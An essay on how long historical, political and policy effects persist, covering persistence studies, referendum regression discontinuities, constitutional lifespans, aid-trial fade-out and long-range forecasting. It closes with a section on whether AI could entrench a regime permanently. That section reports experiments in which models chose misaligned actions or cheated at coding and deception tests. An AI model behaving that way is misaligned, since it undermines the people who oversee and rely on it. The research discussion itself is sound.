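A smooth regional trend changes little over a few kilometres, so it cannot easily explain a sudden jump at an old border. This is a good reason to trust studies that compare the two sides of a well-documented border more than correlations across a continent. Autocorrelation is still a problem, though, because the districts along one side may all share some local advantage, and hundreds of households then amount to only a few independent comparisons. The reasoning also fails if the border was not sharp, as Abad and Maurer argue about the mita.

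The strongest evidence for cultural persistence comes from people who moved away from their ancestral homelands, and Voth considers it crucial to the study of mistrust. But peoples from neighbouring homelands may share attitudes that are older than the slave trade. Evidence from migrants is therefore better for showing that families pass on attitudes than for showing which event produced them.

### Spatial unit roots

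Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson studied an extreme form of spatial similarity for which the usual corrections fail. It resembles a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root. Two independent random walks often appear closely related because each drifts for long periods. A variable with a spatial unit root drifts in the same way across the map. In the basic model, the average squared difference between its values in two places grows in proportion to the distance between them.

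*Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (2025), a guide by Becker, Boll and Voth, reproduces an example with two variables of this kind that are independent of each other, across 722 areas of the United States. One variable appears to explain 33% of the variation in the other, with a t-statistic of 4.05 even after a standard correction.

Müller and Watson's tests reduce a dataset to about 15 weighted averages that capture its broadest geographical patterns. If the variable has a unit root, most of the variation is in the broadest of these patterns. If nearby places are only weakly similar, the variation is spread more evenly. One test looks for evidence against a unit root, and another looks for evidence against weak similarity. When the data are consistent with a unit root, researchers can transform both variables so that the regression relies on differences between places rather than on levels,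 which prevents unrelated geographical trends from looking like cause and effect.

The published version of the guide, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026), comes with commands for Stata, a statistics program that many economists use. Sascha Becker co-wrote the Prussian study and Voth co-wrote the pogrom study, so researchers whose work Kelly criticised have made stricter testing easier. The guide's worked example re-examines data on social mobility in the United States, not a persistence study. It would be useful to apply the commands next to the studies of mistrust, the plough and the pogroms, because Müller and Watson's approach does not depend on dividing a continent into four blocks.

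### Missing null results

Voth accepts that publication bias is a serious problem in this literature and gives witch-hunts as an example. The reasons for expecting medieval anti-Semitism to persist apply equally well to hostility towards women, so one might expect places that persecuted more witches to have less equal gender roles today. Voth knew of no paper showing this. He suspects that the link cannot be proven, and surveys of the field hardly ever discuss findings of no effect.

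The number of possible comparisons makes the problem worse. If researchers tried 20 historical variables against 50 modern outcomes, they would run 1,000 regressions. Even if nothing in the past affected anything in the present, about 50 would be significant at 5%. If nearby places were also as similar as in the simulation of 250 towns, about 380 would have a t-statistic above 2 and about 80 would have one above 4. Researchers can usually think of a story afterwards that explains why two variables are related.

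Voth suggests that researchers register in advance which comparisons they will make, as many development economists already do. He thinks the danger of a spurious finding is smallest when a study measures the same trait at both dates, such as anti-Semitism in 1349 and in the 1930s, because there are fewer combinations to try. Studies that link dissimilar things can reduce the danger by testing an older theory, as the plough study did with Boserup's.

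### The centuries in between

Most persistence studies compare two dates and assume that an event at the earlier one explains differences at the later one. The historian Gareth Austin calls this the compression of history. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit the field with many profound insights but argue that some of its best-known studies share pitfalls.

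Evidence from dates between the supposed cause and the present can show whether a difference persisted. Voth notes that the plough explanation would be more convincing if countries that had used the plough also had less equal gender roles in, say, 1900. If the correlation appeared only after 1950, something more recent would probably be responsible. The same check casts doubt on a study that traces present-day national incomes to technology in 1000 BC, because technology at that date poorly predicts even technology around the time of Christ.

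Evidence from before a supposed cause can also show that a difference already existed. Researchers had treated the division of Germany after 1945 as a natural experiment in how communism affects attitudes. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found that the area that became East Germany already had lower church attendance, more women in paid work and more Communist voters before the division. Some of today's gap might therefore exist even if Germany had never been divided. This suggests that regional culture is very persistent, and that the gap depends less on communist rule than researchers had assumed.

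Ignoring the intervening period can also exaggerate effects. Suppose an event in 1700 improved a region's institutions by ten points, only five of which remain, and the region is now 20% richer. A common method divides the 20% by the five remaining points, which gives a 4% rise in income per point. But the five points that disappeared may also have raised income while they lasted, such as by paying for schools and roads. Dividing by the original ten points gives only 2%. Casey and Klemp developed a correction for this error. According to Voth, it reduces the estimated effect by 9% in the Prussian study and by 45% in a famous study of colonial institutions and national income.

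A legacy can also become undetectable and later reappear. Ottoman armies burned and plundered many Austrian towns on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. Ochsner and Roesel found that these towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century. But in 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support rose most in the towns that the Ottomans had attacked. A researcher who looked only at voting in 2010 could therefore have mistaken a revived memory for three centuries of unbroken hostility, even though the same comparison in 1990 would have shown no legacy of the sieges.

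## How long laws, constitutions and aid programmes keep their effects

To estimate what the mita or the slave trade changed, researchers have to compare the affected places with others, which may have differed for other reasons. Close votes offer a better comparison. When one policy gets 50.3% of the vote and another gets 49.7%, luck has largely decided which becomes law. Researchers can then follow both for decades to see how often the winners are no longer in force and how often the losers pass later anyway, which are the two ways the difference between them shrinks.

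### Narrow wins and narrow defeats

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced the history of more than 800 US state policies put to referendums since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, typically 50%. Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity to estimate how much passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force later.

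Many policies that narrowly failed were adopted within a few years or decades, but the gap between them and the policies that narrowly passed then closed more slowly. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Narrowly passing at a single election therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points.

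Later adoption closed more of the gap than repeal did. If both rates had been constant, these figures would imply that a policy in force had about a 0.3% chance of being repealed each year, while a policy not in force had about a 0.6% chance of being adopted. For a campaigner, the greater risk is therefore that others would have got the policy adopted later anyway, rather than that opponents will repeal it.

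Charities that estimate the value of political campaigns typically assume that a win keeps a policy in place for about five extra years, according to Freitas-Groff's *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), a summary for effective altruists. One estimate credited a campaign with bringing forward rules on US coal plants by 18 months. Freitas-Groff thinks the true average extension is probably at least 100 years.

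The 40-point gap is the effect of winning one vote, and losers can try again. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains why repeat attempts complicate such comparisons. For example, if a district narrowly rejects a spending measure and approves another two years later, its later condition reflects both votes. Freitas-Groff used an existing method to remove the influence of repeat attempts, and estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points. The method relies on the strong assumption that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one. But a campaign plausibly matters more when nobody else is pursuing the idea than when its supporters will try again at the next election.

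### Why old decisions stay in place

Freitas-Groff tested whether trivial laws survive because nobody bothers to repeal them, by rating each policy's importance on a five-point scale and collecting official forecasts of its effect on state finances. Neither measure predicted how long the gap lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap larger, because states often repeal such laws. The results were also very similar across topics and political leanings, although there were too few cases to say much about any one topic, such as pollution.

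Declining public attention is the explanation that best fits the data. Questions tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and neither side reopens the matter. As this explanation predicts, the gap was somewhat smaller for policies that directly affected many people or that had been in the news well before the election.

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, proposed a different mechanism, in which beneficiaries respond to a policy in ways that make it more valuable to them. A farmer who gets a subsidy for growing maize might buy a maize harvester, and would then lose more if the subsidy ended. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies generally gain support in this way or that voters change their minds after seeing the results. It may still happen in particular cases. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that a president's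 decision can survive a hostile successor if it strengthens the groups that want it, and gives the example of the Obama administration's lenient approach to cannabis, which the Trump administration left in place.

If attention is the main cause, whether many laws are in force has little to do with what voters now want. Policy then depends heavily on the few people who decide which questions to raise, and bad laws can last as long as good ones.

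The gap does not last as long where the two sides can bargain. Freitas-Groff found that when tax measures and bills in the US Congress fail, weaker versions often pass later. In these cases, a defeat affects how strong the eventual law is more than whether there is one. Apart from this exception, smaller datasets covering shorter periods show a similar pattern for legislation and for referendums outside the United States.

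Popular policies may also be more likely to pass eventually. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support. States that require a supermajority provide a partial check, because a policy that narrowly passes or fails there can still have broad support. The gap looked similar in those states, though the estimates are noisy and a supermajority rule also makes repeal harder.

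Close elections can also have lasting effects because US legislators who barely win gain the advantages of incumbency and often go on to long careers, according to an LSE article (2015). They keep voting as they did at the start, even in moderate districts that disagree with many of their positions, with no sign that they adapt to their voters. The effect can last for decades, but it ends when the legislator leaves office.

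### Land votes that campaigners won the second time

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes and found that advocates often reversed a narrow defeat. Their data cover 1,640 referendums held between 1988 and 2012, in which 1,031 US municipalities asked voters to pay for preserving open land. In the five years after a close vote, municipalities where the measure had narrowly failed held 0.47 more referendums than those where it had narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more.

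Measures received more support on the second attempt. Where the first had failed by less than ten points, the margin improved by about 11 points on average. Gill and colleagues suggest that voters may become more favourable to a topic as they see it repeatedly, or that an unusually poor result is likely to be followed by a more typical one.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Freitas-Groff also found that many defeated policies pass early on, and the land study stops after five years, before a levelling off could show. Even so, 0.28 extra successes in five years suggests much faster catching up than in the state data. Three differences between the studies could explain this gap.

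- Land preservation has organised advocates who keep working on it whether or not there is a vote, so attention does not lapse in the same way.
- A request for money is easy to adjust. Municipalities that failed asked for less the next time, relative to those that succeeded, though this pattern was weak among close votes.
- Gill and colleagues could not tell whether a later vote concerned the same land. Some apparent reversals may be new projects, and some winners may have held fewer votes because they already had what they wanted.

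A second vote does not fully undo the first. On average, municipalities that initially rejected conservation funding never reached the same level of funding as those that initially approved it. If a developer builds on a farm between the two votes, approving the money later will not restore the farm.

### Extending the curve beyond a century

The gap between passed and failed policies closed more slowly as time passed. It fell from 100 points to 40 in a century, and Freitas-Groff puts its half-life at about 50 years, which implies that it closed at about 1.4% a year in the first half of the century and 0.45% a year in the second. If the gap had closed at a constant rate, the same drop would mean a rate of about 0.9% a year, and almost nothing would remain after 1,000 years.

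The table extends the curve in three ways, each of which gives a gap of 40 points after 100 years.

| Assumption | Gap after 200 years | Gap after 1,000 years | Average extra years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes at 0.92% a year throughout | 16 points | 0.01 points | 109 |
| It closes at 1.4% a year for 50 years, then at 0.45% | 26 points | 0.7 points | 148 |
| It closes at 1.4% a year for 50 years, then loses a fifth each time the elapsed time doubles | 32 points | 19 points | No limit |

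The last two rows are identical at 50 and 100 years and differ by only six points at 200. After 1,000 years, the gap in one row is more than 25 times the gap in the other. The last row also implies a difference of two points after a million years, which is implausible because the state of Oregon will surely no longer exist. The existing data can't show which curve is right, because only referendums from the first quarter of the twentieth century are old enough to provide a 100-year result.

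The curve may flatten because policies become more secure as they age, or only because the fragile ones disappear first. If the second explanation is right, durable policies are secure from the time they pass, and the practical task is to recognise them. Freitas-Groff found few characteristics that would help identify them.

The study is evidence against the claim that political effects usually disappear within a few years. But they could still disappear within a few centuries, which is what most sceptics of longtermism need to show.

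### The lifespans of constitutions

National constitutions often last only a few decades, although their drafters intend them to endure. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) examined records of every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 new constitutions, of which 192 were still in force. Half were likely to have ended within 18 years, and only 19% were likely to reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

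Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average lifespan fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years afterwards. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the rest were too recent to have done so.

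As with referendums, the risk eventually falls with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) presents a curve from the book that shows a constitution's yearly risk of ending, which rises until about age 15 and then declines steadily. The survival figures fit this, implying an average loss of 3.9% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% a year from then until age 50.

According to Elkins and colleagues, when a constitution ends, it is usually because a leader wants more power than it allows, often during a war or another crisis. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued a new one. Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, because a leader can change the rules without discarding the document. Ginsburg and Melton give this as the main reason Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814.

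Constitutional amendments are usually small, though a constitution that survives by changing may preserve little of what its drafters wanted. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between the versions before and after a year with amendments. Replacements also keep much of the old content, with a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor. Some of that similarity may exist between any two constitutions, so it may not all be inherited.

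A constitution can also last for a longer or shorter time than the political system it was written under. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian. In Chile, the constitution that General Pinochet commissioned in 1980 remained in force, with significant amendments, after the country became a democracy.

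These lifespans are weaker evidence than the referendum study because they show how long constitutions last once adopted, but not what would have happened if a country's convention had chosen differently. Adopting a constitution may change a country's history for good even if the document is soon replaced. It may also make little difference even if the document lasts, because the same arrangement would have emerged without it.

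### When a law survives but its effect does not

Freitas-Groff's data record whether a policy, or some version of it, is in force, not whether it still changes anything. A ban on cages for hens could remain law for a century, but it would stop making a difference once every farmer had given up cages for commercial reasons. The ban would also make less difference if states without it had passed another law that shrank the egg industry. Freitas-Groff suspects that such loose substitutes are uncommon. They should be easier to find in some policy areas than in others, so if they were common, the results should vary by topic, and they hardly do.

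A law can also stop mattering because it becomes obsolete. If the legal difference fades at 0.92% a year, the expected benefit is 109 years. Adding a 3% chance each year that technology or markets make the law irrelevant reduces that to about 26. In the online discussion of the study, Vasco Grilo argued that charities' short time horizons may already allow for this, since analysts who assume a longer period should also assume a smaller benefit per year. Freitas-Groff agreed that the length of the period and the yearly benefit are linked, and said 50 to 100 years might be reasonable, but still considered five to ten years far too short. He added that, for anyone who expects AI to transform society, that change may do more than repeal to limit how long a policy matters.

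An effect can also outlive its cause, as the mita's supposed legacy illustrates. A temporary programme may leave people with new habits or beliefs, make something they want to do later easier, or bring them into surroundings where the change benefits them. Researchers have to measure people's lives directly to find out how often this happens. Randomised trials of aid programmes let them do this with a real comparison group.

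### Aid programmes after ten or twenty years

In one Ugandan trial, the government gave groups of young adults grants worth about $400 per person to start a trade. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that recipients earned 38% more than the comparison group after four years. Recipients kept their gains, but after nine years the earnings gap had closed, mainly because people without grants had found other ways to raise their incomes. In the formula's terms, q was high and r was low. The grants had brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway, although recipients still owned more assets and were more likely to do skilled work.

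A trial in West Bengal had more durable effects. Very poor households received an asset such as livestock, training and a small temporary allowance. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma found that the gains in consumption grew for seven years and remained after ten. One possible reason for the contrast is that the poorest households had fewer ways to catch up without help, which would make q lower.

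The longest-running debate about whether an aid programme's effects fade concerns deworming. In a trial that began in 1998, pupils at some Kenyan primary schools received two to three more years of deworming than pupils at others. Joan Hamory and colleagues reported in 2021 that, twenty years later, those given the extra treatment spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. GiveWell had treated the income gain as constant throughout a working life. Critics argued that the follow-up surveys seemed to show the gain shrinking, and that GiveWell's estimate should reflect this.

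This choice can change the estimate substantially, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose surveys find an earnings gain of 12% in year 10 and 8% in year 20. If the difference is only noise, the best estimate is a steady 10%, which adds up to four years' earnings over the 40 years from year 10 to year 50. If the decline is real and continues at the same rate, about 4% a year, the total is 2.4 years' earnings. Someone who thought decay twice as likely as constancy would estimate about 2.9 years' earnings, the weighted average of the two.

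The data are rarely enough to choose between the two models. If each survey's estimate had an independent standard error of four percentage points, a fall from 12% to 8% could easily be due to chance. A model with decay also always fits at least as well as one without, because a constant effect is the special case in which the decay rate is zero. A slightly better fit therefore does not prove that the benefit fades. Any judgement depends partly on what usually happens with similar programmes, and few trials have follow-ups this long.

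In the deworming example, the choice of model changes the total by a factor of less than two, because people eventually stop working. Calculations about the far future have no such limit. But deworming may affect more than earnings. Michael Walker and colleagues found in 2023 that the children of people who had received the extra treatment were 22% less likely to die before age five.

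## How well long-range effects can be predicted

Researchers on the Kenyan deworming trial waited twenty years to learn how it had changed people's earnings. Anyone deciding in 1998 whether to fund deworming had to predict that effect, and anyone who wants to help people in later centuries has to predict effects they will never see. It therefore matters how quickly predictions get worse over longer periods, both for the claim that long-run effects cancel out and for the objection that we are clueless about them.

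### Predicting outcomes and predicting effects

Most forecasters predict outcomes, such as whether a country will test a nuclear weapon within 25 years. Someone choosing between actions needs to predict effects, meaning how much each action would change the outcome. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. A forecaster might correctly expect a country to build a bomb but have no idea whether sanctions would delay it. A researcher might predict how much deworming raises earnings without knowing what Kenyans will earn in twenty years, because a recession would lower the earnings of treated and untreated people alike.

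Predicted effects are also much harder to check than predicted outcomes, because researchers have to wait for the outcome and also work out what would have happened otherwise. That usually takes a randomised trial or something close to one, such as a narrowly decided referendum. As a result, nearly all the evidence on long-range forecasting concerns outcomes.

### Weighing a forecast against a prior

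Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a report by David Bernard, is a rare attempt to measure how well people can predict effects. It uses a model by Duncan Webb in which a forecast of an action's benefit in a given year is a noisy signal, equal to the true benefit plus a random error. The error is zero on average, but its variance grows with the time horizon. The forecaster combines the signal with a prior, which is what they would have expected before studying the action. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves and the prior has a mean of zero, the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

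w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Thorstad uses this formula, in a different form, to argue that long-run effects cancel out. Webb extends it by letting the noise depend on the horizon, so researchers can estimate how quickly w falls.

If the noise variance starts at a quarter of the prior variance and keeps doubling, the weight on the forecast falls from 80% to 67%, 50%, 33%, 20%, 11% and then 6%. The first doubling cuts the weight by about a sixth, but later ones almost halve it each time.

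The long-run result depends on how fast the noise grows. If the noise doubles every 50 years, the weight eventually halves every 50 years, and even a benefit the forecaster expects to last forever has a finite total value. If the noise grows by the same amount each year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the weight falls slowly enough that the total keeps growing without limit.

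### Forecasting the results of aid trials

Bernard estimated the growth of noise from eight randomised trials of development programmes. They include the trials of deworming, the grants to young adults in Uganda and the programme for very poor households in West Bengal. The others tested cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, grants in Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and a grant and an HIV course in Kenya.

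The forecasts came from a statistical technique called the surrogate index. Researchers use a separate dataset to learn how earlier outcomes, such as health and schooling, relate to later ones, such as income. They then apply this relationship to a trial's early results to predict later outcomes for the treated and untreated groups. The forecast effect is the difference between the two predictions. Bernard compared it with the effect eventually measured in the trial.

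The horizons ranged from 1 to 20 years. Some results are harder to predict than others at any horizon, so Bernard compared forecasts of the same result made from different amounts of early data. For example, predicting a ten-year effect from six years of data has a four-year horizon, while predicting it from two years has an eight-year horizon.

The forecasts were too low by 0.047 standard deviations on average. After Bernard corrected for this, the squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year. For the prior variance he used 0.054, the variance of the true effects across the trials. If the noise keeps growing in a straight line, it equals the prior variance after about 60 years. The weight on the forecast falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168. (The report's introduction gives 1,600 years for the first figure, which does not match its table of results.)

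These figures are very uncertain. The estimated growth rate is smaller than its standard error of 0.0011, so the data are compatible with no growth or with growth three times as fast. Twenty years of data are also too few to establish whether the noise grows linearly, so Bernard's post for Rethink Priorities includes two curved alternatives with exponents chosen for illustration. The last column of the table considers an action with the same forecast benefit every year for a million years, and shows how many years of that benefit we can justifiably count based on the forecast in each case.

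| How the noise grows | Weight reaches 10% after | Weight reaches 1% after | Years of benefit to count, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than a straight line (exponent 1.5) | 68 years | 337 years | 38 |
| Straight line, upper end of the 95% interval | 158 years | 1,735 years | 190 |
| Straight line, best estimate | 561 years | 6,168 years | 600 |
| Slower than a straight line (exponent 2/3) | 13,276 years | 484,318 years | 16,500 |

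Even in the most favourable row, the discount removes more than 98% of the forecast benefit. However, the totals in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 400, entirely because of the assumed shape of the curve.

The trials may also make prediction look easier than it is. Researchers are more likely to follow up after ten or twenty years if the early effects were large and seemed likely to last. And a method that predicts the incomes of people in a trial well may do much worse at predicting the effects of political reform or new technology.

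### What the model assumes about distant effects

Bernard's estimate of the benefit shrinks for later years only because the forecast predicts the true benefit less well, so his result doesn't show that effects fade. He uses the same forecast benefit for every year and assumes that the true benefits vary as widely in 5,000 years as they do next year.

The best estimate shrinks towards zero because the prior has a mean of zero, which implies that an unstudied action is equally likely to help or to harm. Bernard considers this reasonable for an action picked at random, and cites the common finding that most social programmes do not work. If a forecast of 100 is given a weight of 10%, the best estimate is 10 with a prior mean of zero but 55 with a prior mean of 50. Chappell's presumption that wealth and knowledge help in the long run amounts to a positive prior mean. Philosophers who believe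 in complex cluelessness would deny that there are good grounds for picking any single number, including zero.

The assumption of constant prior variance also matters. If true effects fade, they vary less at distant dates, so the same amount of noise accounts for more of the variation in forecasts. On Bernard's best estimate, a forecast for 100 years ahead has a weight of 38%. If true effects have shrunk to 40% of their original size by then, as the gap between passed and failed referendums did, their variance is 16% of what it was and the weight drops to 9%. Fading therefore lowers the estimate both by reducing the benefit a forecaster should predict and by making that prediction less informative.

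Small differences may instead tend to compound, making true effects vary more at distant dates. If their variance grew as fast as the noise, the weight on the forecast would never fall. We can't tell from the eight trials which assumption is right for the next thousand years.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasts of outcomes comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated people, 47 in all, how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 border changes and secessions were. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

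Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other uses the actual frequency of change as the probability of change in every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

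| Question and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasters beat both rules at 25 years, which some sceptics had thought impossible. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that occurred within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

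This success is small, and it came on slow-moving questions that Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to give forecasters a fair chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The result could also easily have gone the other way. Specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% from the others, so a single war would have made the specialists less accurate than the others on that question.

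Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors and extrapolated them. They projected that the forecasters would do no better than a coin toss on borders after about 50 years, and that the nuclear specialists would still do better than one after 100. But a coin toss is a very weak benchmark for rare events. It scores 0.25, where lower is better, while predicting no change in nuclear status scored 0.12 over 25 years.

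*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, attributes the contrast between the two topics, nuclear proliferation and border changes, to how regular their causes are. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives, which a specialist can check. Borders change in many different ways that depend on local circumstances. If this explanation is right, the effects of an action should be easier to predict when it works through a few well-understood steps than when it works through politics or culture.

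The same reply concedes that policy-makers need forecasts of their policies' effects. They would gain only a little from knowing that Iran has a 30% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within a year, and much more from knowing how tighter or looser sanctions would change that chance. Even John Maynard Keynes's famous forecast of 1919 gave limited guidance of this kind. He warned correctly that the peace terms imposed on Germany would breed resentment and conflict, but he could not have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that many people who shared his view of the treaty later supported appeasing Hitler.

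### Why older forecasts teach little

Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by scoring old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

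Muehlhauser also found few cases with a simple method to compare the forecast against, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecast was impressive. For example, someone predicted in 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter.

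Economic statistics avoid some of these problems, because researchers can apply a forecasting method to old data and compare its predictions with what followed. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of some long-horizon macroeconomic forecasts*, did this for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They found simple methods that were well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. They found none at 50 years. Even a well-calibrated range can be too wide to be useful. The random walk, one of the successful methods, uses today's value as its best guess for any future year and widens the range as the horizon lengthens.

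There are almost no predictions looking more than a century ahead that can be scored for accuracy. In a talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney says that accurate, non-trivial predictions that far ahead are very hard to find, while notable failures are easy to find. The subject is attracting more attention. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, has a chapter by Bernard and Eva Vivalt on the prospects of forecasting the far future.

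### AI forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at short-range forecasting. In a 2023 tournament, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4 were significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human participants, and not significantly more accurate than answering 50% to every question. Newer systems have narrowed the gap with human forecasters.

This progress provides little evidence about forecasts over centuries. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, so developers can see which methods work and improve them, but no one can get such feedback on a 500-year forecast. Even matching the best human forecasters would help little at horizons where those forecasters have no record of success. Most of the questions are also about what will happen, not what difference an action would make.

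AI could make long-range forecasting easier to study. A system trained only on text from before 1900 could make hundred-year forecasts that researchers could check today, provided no later information had slipped into the training data. Such a test would cover only one century, but it could include thousands of questions, and researchers could compare the system's probabilities with forecasts from simple methods.

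### Claims that need little forecasting skill

Some statements about the distant future require almost no foresight. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a physicist can calculate that about three-quarters of a buried store will remain after 10,000 years, whatever happens in politics. It is much harder to predict whether it will harm anyone. Simple arithmetic can also give a long-run risk if the yearly risk is known. A steady 1% yearly risk of nuclear war means a 63% risk over a century, but Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters tend to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthens.

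Claims about absorbing states, which the world cannot leave once it enters them, are the most important examples. If humanity dies out, we can predict that it will still be extinct in a million years without predicting what happens in between. Webb's model, in which noise grows every year, suits ordinary projects better than attempts to avoid an absorbing state, because most of the uncertainty about such a state is whether the world will enter it. Once that is settled, the distant future becomes easier to predict.

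Someone trying to prevent extinction can therefore concentrate on the period of danger, which may last only decades. They still need to judge whether their action lowers the risk, how long humanity would survive if it avoided this danger (the hazard in Tarsney's models), and whether its survival would be good. Asteroids are the easiest case, because engineers can also calculate how far a push would move one.

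Most other threats have no comparable science. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to estimate how likely such catastrophes are. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had substantially changed the other's mind. Judging how much a particular action would change those probabilities is harder still.

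## Whether control built on AI would in fact last

Nobody has run a country with AI, so no track record can settle whether AI could make a regime permanent. But the claim depends on five conditions, which are easier to examine one at a time:

- The founders can give AI a fixed goal.
- The goal survives as the AI learns and engineers copy it.
- No rival or rebellion overturns the regime.
- No shock destroys it.
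- The people in power want it to last.

Researchers have begun to run experiments that bear on the first two. The other three depend mainly on history and argument.

### Giving AI a fixed goal

Engineers cannot write a goal into one part of a current AI model and leave the rest alone. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and training it to follow one value can change how it behaves on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measured these side effects across 66 values. The model's internal activity while applying a value predicted the side effects significantly better than a written description of the value did. Founders who trained an AI on a constitution could therefore not rely on its wording to predict what else the training would change.

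Training can also have helpful side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model outperformed one trained as usual on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at coding. If good behaviour spreads like this, founders would not have to foresee every case.

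They would still have to check that they had succeeded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a wide range of alignment tests, the average correlation between tests was only about 0.1, so doing well on one test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Developers can now steer a model's behavior in a chosen direction, but cannot confirm that it will behave that way in untested situations.

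### Keeping the goal as the AI learns

A comment in an online discussion, *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, objects that digital error correction does not protect the higher levels of an AI system. Error correction can restore a weight that has changed by accident, but a system that learns has to change its weights, and there is no stored original to check the new ones against. The usual remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the first AI. This would preserve the weights exactly, but the copy might misjudge a world very different from the one it learned about.

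Several experiments in 2026 tested whether values survive further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. Models first learn from a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. For one model, about 1% of this text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In test scenarios with two possible actions, that model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. Both models then had the same further training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the synthetic documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

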